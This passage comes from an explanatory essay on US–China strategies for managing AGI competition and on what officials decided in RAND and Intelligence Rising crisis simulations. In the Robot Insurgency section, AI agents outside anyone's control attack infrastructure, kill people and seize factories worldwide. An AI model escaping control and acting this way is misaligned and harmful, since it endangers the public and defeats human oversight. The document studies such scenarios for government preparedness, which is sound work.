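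Hendrycks and Khoja were more pessimistic in 2025, writing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest reply that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. They concede that their measures would probably fail if a rival were sure that the United States would gain such an advantage and wanted to use it. A rival's restraint therefore depends on doubts that each new American breakthrough could remove.

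Some object that restraint helps adversaries. Proponents of restraint answer that it would spare the United States a terrible war. During the Cold War, American leaders sometimes arranged their nuclear forces to keep the peace rather than to win.

### An AI cartel

Traditional arms control limits things inspectors can count. Some contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues argue that this approach is poorly suited to AGI, and propose an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications.

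One proposal is an AI cartel, in which producers would agree to limit what they supply. The Nuclear Suppliers Group does something similar for nuclear technology, with member countries coordinating controls on exports that could help others build a bomb. An AI cartel could take advantage of the fact that only a few companies in two countries build the most advanced models. Members could keep making money from civilian AI while jointly holding back the most dangerous military uses, so each would have something to lose if the arrangement broke down. A general pause lacks this advantage because it would require them to give up the civilian income too.

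Civilian AI is hard to separate from military AI. The public and the Chinese armed forces both use DeepSeek's models. A model that finds software flaws can help repair a hospital's computers or attack them. Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, and a bomb needs much more enrichment than fuel for most power stations, but a general-purpose model may need only different instructions to go from civilian to military use.

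Developers outside the cartel are also a problem. Open-weight models follow so closely behind the best closed ones that a cartel would control the most dangerous capabilities for only a few months unless it also restrained open-weight developers.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have agreed to much less than any of these plans would require. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had decided to start a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). It would be the first such dialogue under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

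Chinese officials defended distillation when AI came up in talks in July. That month, five people familiar with the plans said the US and China would hold a dialogue on AI in September, according to Chen (2026) in *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised both sides to keep the dialogue modest, with technical experts exchanging good practice on shared problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable models, and to leave out export controls. A 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled, and they thought delegations should combine senior officials with real technical experts.

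Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's trip to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the White House on 24 September, Xi said AI must always remain under human control. The governments then announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

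The American and Chinese announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to "AI". According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. Trump had told reporters earlier that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that bold joint action is very difficult because they believe in AI's competitive value.

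On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would help prevent misunderstandings and let the US and China share methods of testing advanced models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, the public still didn't know who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

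Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without one, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

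The Shenzhen pledge could make accidental war less likely, for example by ruling out the automated retaliation in the Centre for Future Generations' "Hot war" ending. But neither side can easily check the other's compliance, and an officer who approves an AI's recommendation within seconds is technically "involved". The pledge does not reduce the motive for preventive war, because it does not limit how powerful either country's AI can become. The United States tightened its chip restrictions the same week, and Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

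The incident channel could help if a data centre failed and its owner suspected sabotage, though a guilty government would have no reason to confess. It will be most useful if each side reports bad news early. The cryptographic weaknesses that American companies found in 2026 were an obvious test of this, and China seems to have learned of them only from public statements. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

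Nearly every measure described here would fail if a breakthrough stayed secret and was complete within weeks. Rivals would have no time to sabotage it, build defences or negotiate. Only limits already built into the winner's systems and laws could protect rivals. The table compares the assumptions about a lead behind each approach.

| Approach | Speed | Visibility | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
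| MAIM | Slow enough for rivals to detect a project and sabotage it | Rivals can tell a dangerous project from ordinary AI work | The lead could become permanent, but sabotage can prevent that |
| AGI Rideout | Slow enough for defences to catch up with new weapons | Defenders notice new weapons in time, even if they can't follow the race | A country can survive being behind until it recovers |
| Restraint | Slow enough to put safeguards in place before the lead is overwhelming | Rivals can see the safeguards but are unsure how great the danger is | The promise has to last as long as the lead, so a short lead is easier |
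| AI cartel | Slow enough for members to keep revising the rules | Members can tell military uses from civilian ones | Members stay well ahead of outsiders |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Slow enough for officials to consult each other | Each side notices its own incidents and reports them | No particular assumption |

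## What officials and experts decide in simulated AGI crises

Sabotage, restraint and crisis channels all depend on what a few officials decide when they learn of a breakthrough. No government has yet faced that decision, so RAND stages it as a game. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. RAND supplies the crisis, and the players decide what they want to do about it. RAND's eight written scenarios instead describe how a future unfolds, and formal race games are built on assumptions about what each side wants.

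Rich Girven of RAND wrote in October 2025 that his team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours per exercise, that is about 13 players in each. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports "hundreds" of simulations. RAND's reports on three of the scenarios cover 20 exercises.

### How the exercises work

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the format in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. A session has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. Each player represents a committee member but doesn't have to imitate the person who holds the job. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

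In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information, then answers questions. The players discuss what the crisis means for national security, consider courses of action proposed by their imaginary staffs, and advise the president. A second briefing then changes the crisis, usually for the worse. Afterwards the players reconsider their first decision, and in some sessions they work backwards to identify what could have prevented the crisis.

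Notetakers record the discussion. RAND analysts then compare the notes from different runs and pick out the judgments the players' advice depended on, and the capabilities and ready-made plans they wished they had. The results are therefore lists of issues, with few counts of how many people favoured each option.

The next table shows who took part in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, a scenario about a cyberattack.

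| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The officials included former deputy secretaries, civil servants and military officers. But two-thirds of the players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and only the fourth run consisted entirely of officials. RAND also looked for people who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, so the players may have known more about AI than a real committee would.

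### Two Moonshots

The exercise closest to a sudden breakthrough is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report the results in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. That is about 16 times the private investment in Chinese AI that Stanford counted in its 2026 report. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

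The players first had to decide how much of this to believe. China's timetable depended on AGI being technically possible within a year, and the American company had an obvious reason to impress the people it was asking for help. The US government faced a similar situation in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI reported weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Government cryptographers could check those reports mathematically, but there is no agreed test for AGI.

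The players also debated what was limiting American companies. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified ways to give the laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Some of their other options could have helped American AI while making relations with China less stable in a crisis.

How seriously players considered those riskier options depended on what they thought a first-mover advantage would be like. Players who thought AGI would bring such an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Players who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

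An example with invented numbers shows how much an official's advice can depend on whether they think whoever gets AGI first will keep the advantage. Suppose an aggressive programme makes the United States 20 percentage points more likely to reach AGI first, but raises the chance of war with China by two points. An official who thinks war would be five times as bad as permanent inferiority would find the programme worth the risk only if they saw more than a 50 percent chance that the advantage would last. Two officials who agree about everything else could give the president opposite advice because one puts that chance at 40 percent and the other at 60.

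The influence could also run the other way. Someone who already favours confronting China may more readily believe in a lasting first-mover advantage, and may use it to justify advice they would have given anyway. The discussions can't show which explanation applies.

Players' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. A system that does most office work well would leave years for laws and treaties, but even a three-month review might be too slow for one that will quickly improve itself far beyond human ability. Players who defined AGI differently could therefore seem to disagree about policy. Predd and colleagues report that the players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage, and what its owner could gain from it in the long run. Judging by Sytsma's model, this would be hard,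 because whether a lead lasts depends on feedback that may take years to measure.

The exercise assumes that China is sprinting towards AGI, although China's real approach is mixed. No participant played China, so the players could debate whether a step would provoke Beijing, but they never found out how an opponent would respond.

### When nobody knows who attacked

Robot Insurgency tests a different kind of uncertainty, about who is attacking and why. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack from an unknown source hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. A week later in the story, investigators confirm that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and seizing factories, and their motives are unknown.

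The players in all four runs tried to work out who was behind the attack, because each answer called for a different response. Smith and colleagues report these choices:

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
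| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI spreading |

The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. Acting on the most likely explanation might not be good enough. If officials thought there was a 40 percent chance that China was responsible, a 35 percent chance that it was an AI and a 25 percent chance that it was terrorists, a response aimed at China would have a 60 percent chance of targeting the wrong culprit, and it could start a war with the country whose help they needed.

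Fear of another attack pushed players towards more aggressive and preventive action, which could make them less willing to wait to find out who was responsible. They therefore looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever it was. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

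Even defensive measures were hard to carry out. The players wanted to switch off the riskiest machines, but they didn't know which machines were vulnerable or whether the government could organise a shutdown. Private companies own much of the equipment, and some of it comes from abroad. Two groups also discussed the public's role. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared they would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

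Once they knew an AI was responsible, all four groups looked for ways to attack it. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In every run, some players also wanted to continue developing AI during the crisis because they expected to need it to defend against AI-enabled attacks. A disaster caused by AI might therefore give a government a new reason to develop the technology further.

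Players in all the groups thought they would need to work with China, and said setting up a back channel before any crisis would help. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is a step towards this.

The players learn within a week who was responsible, which probably makes the scenario easier than a real crisis. A real government might wait months for an answer, or get several conflicting ones. Finding the culprit would be even harder if rivals were covertly sabotaging each other's AI projects, as they would under MAIM.

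### Later exercises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published in April, describes a larger set of exercises, with ten runs and 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players' advice depended partly on whether they thought AI had transformed the biological threat or only made an existing one worse. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or go after the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better surveillance to detect outbreaks early.

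RAND's European branch used the same method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet whose government had funded and publicly backed FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and damaging a company the state considered strategically important.

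The officials spent time arguing over whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem, because no one had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The government could pressure the company it had funded, but it had no similar leverage over a model that anyone could download.

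These officials faced much the same problem as the American players in Two Moonshots, who had to judge a company's claim about its own AI. Drawing partly on five other tabletop exercises, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) conclude in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time. They want businesses and civil society groups to fill some of the gaps.

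### Intelligence Rising

In an older game, Intelligence Rising, players also represent the other side. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing it in the late 2010s. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play in total.

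Four teams usually take part, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, every team divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", which shows what a team must discover before it can build each application. It can also take two policy actions it invents itself. The teams commit to their choices without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator then works out the results. The game tracks each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength.

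Races between the teams repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements, which then came under strain. Companies and governments wanted different things, cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of AI development. These patterns fit the formal models in which each side races because it can't trust the other to stop. But players also tried to cooperate without an outside authority telling them to.

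TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. This was the moderator's own guess. It is reasonable and resembles *Mushroom Cloud Computing*, but a moderator who thought sanctions would weaken China's ability to fight could have sent the game in a different direction.

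The lessons also come from structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators, so they depend on what three people noticed and remembered. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Its designers also wrote the technology tree, so a finding that AI capabilities can change rapidly partly reflects what they put into it.

### What the games can establish

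Both sets of games are good at showing which missing facts would change participants' advice. Before playing Robot Insurgency, an official might not have realised that a plan for responding to a Chinese cyberattack could ruin the response to a rogue AI. Knowing this, the government could improve its ability to trace attacks, whether or not the scenario is likely. Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as preparedness rather than prediction.

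These games are much weaker evidence of how governments would usually behave. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to cooperate with China against the rogue AI. But even if RAND had picked the groups at random from everyone who might advise a president, and only 47 percent of such groups would choose to cooperate, all four would still do so about one time in 20. RAND did not pick them at random, and it made small changes to the scenario between runs. Players in the same room also influence each other, so the 50 players are closer to four observations than to 50.

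A better test of the first-mover finding would be to tell half the groups that rivals will probably catch up within six months, and the other half that rivals never will. If the second half consistently recommended more aggressive action, their belief about rivals would be the likely cause. RAND plans something similar for Robot Insurgency, with new runs in which players might be able to trace the attack quickly or have better-protected infrastructure.

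In 2022, Jake Sullivan organised a simulation of a US–China AI arms race, including the possible arrival of AGI, in the White House Situation Room, according to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*. The results are classified, so governments may already know more than the public does about how officials would respond.

More players and better experiments would not show what AGI can do, because someone has to decide that before each game. If players are told that AI agents can seize the world's factories, they will plan for that, however unlikely it is. So even if a hundred groups agreed that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others, they could all be wrong.
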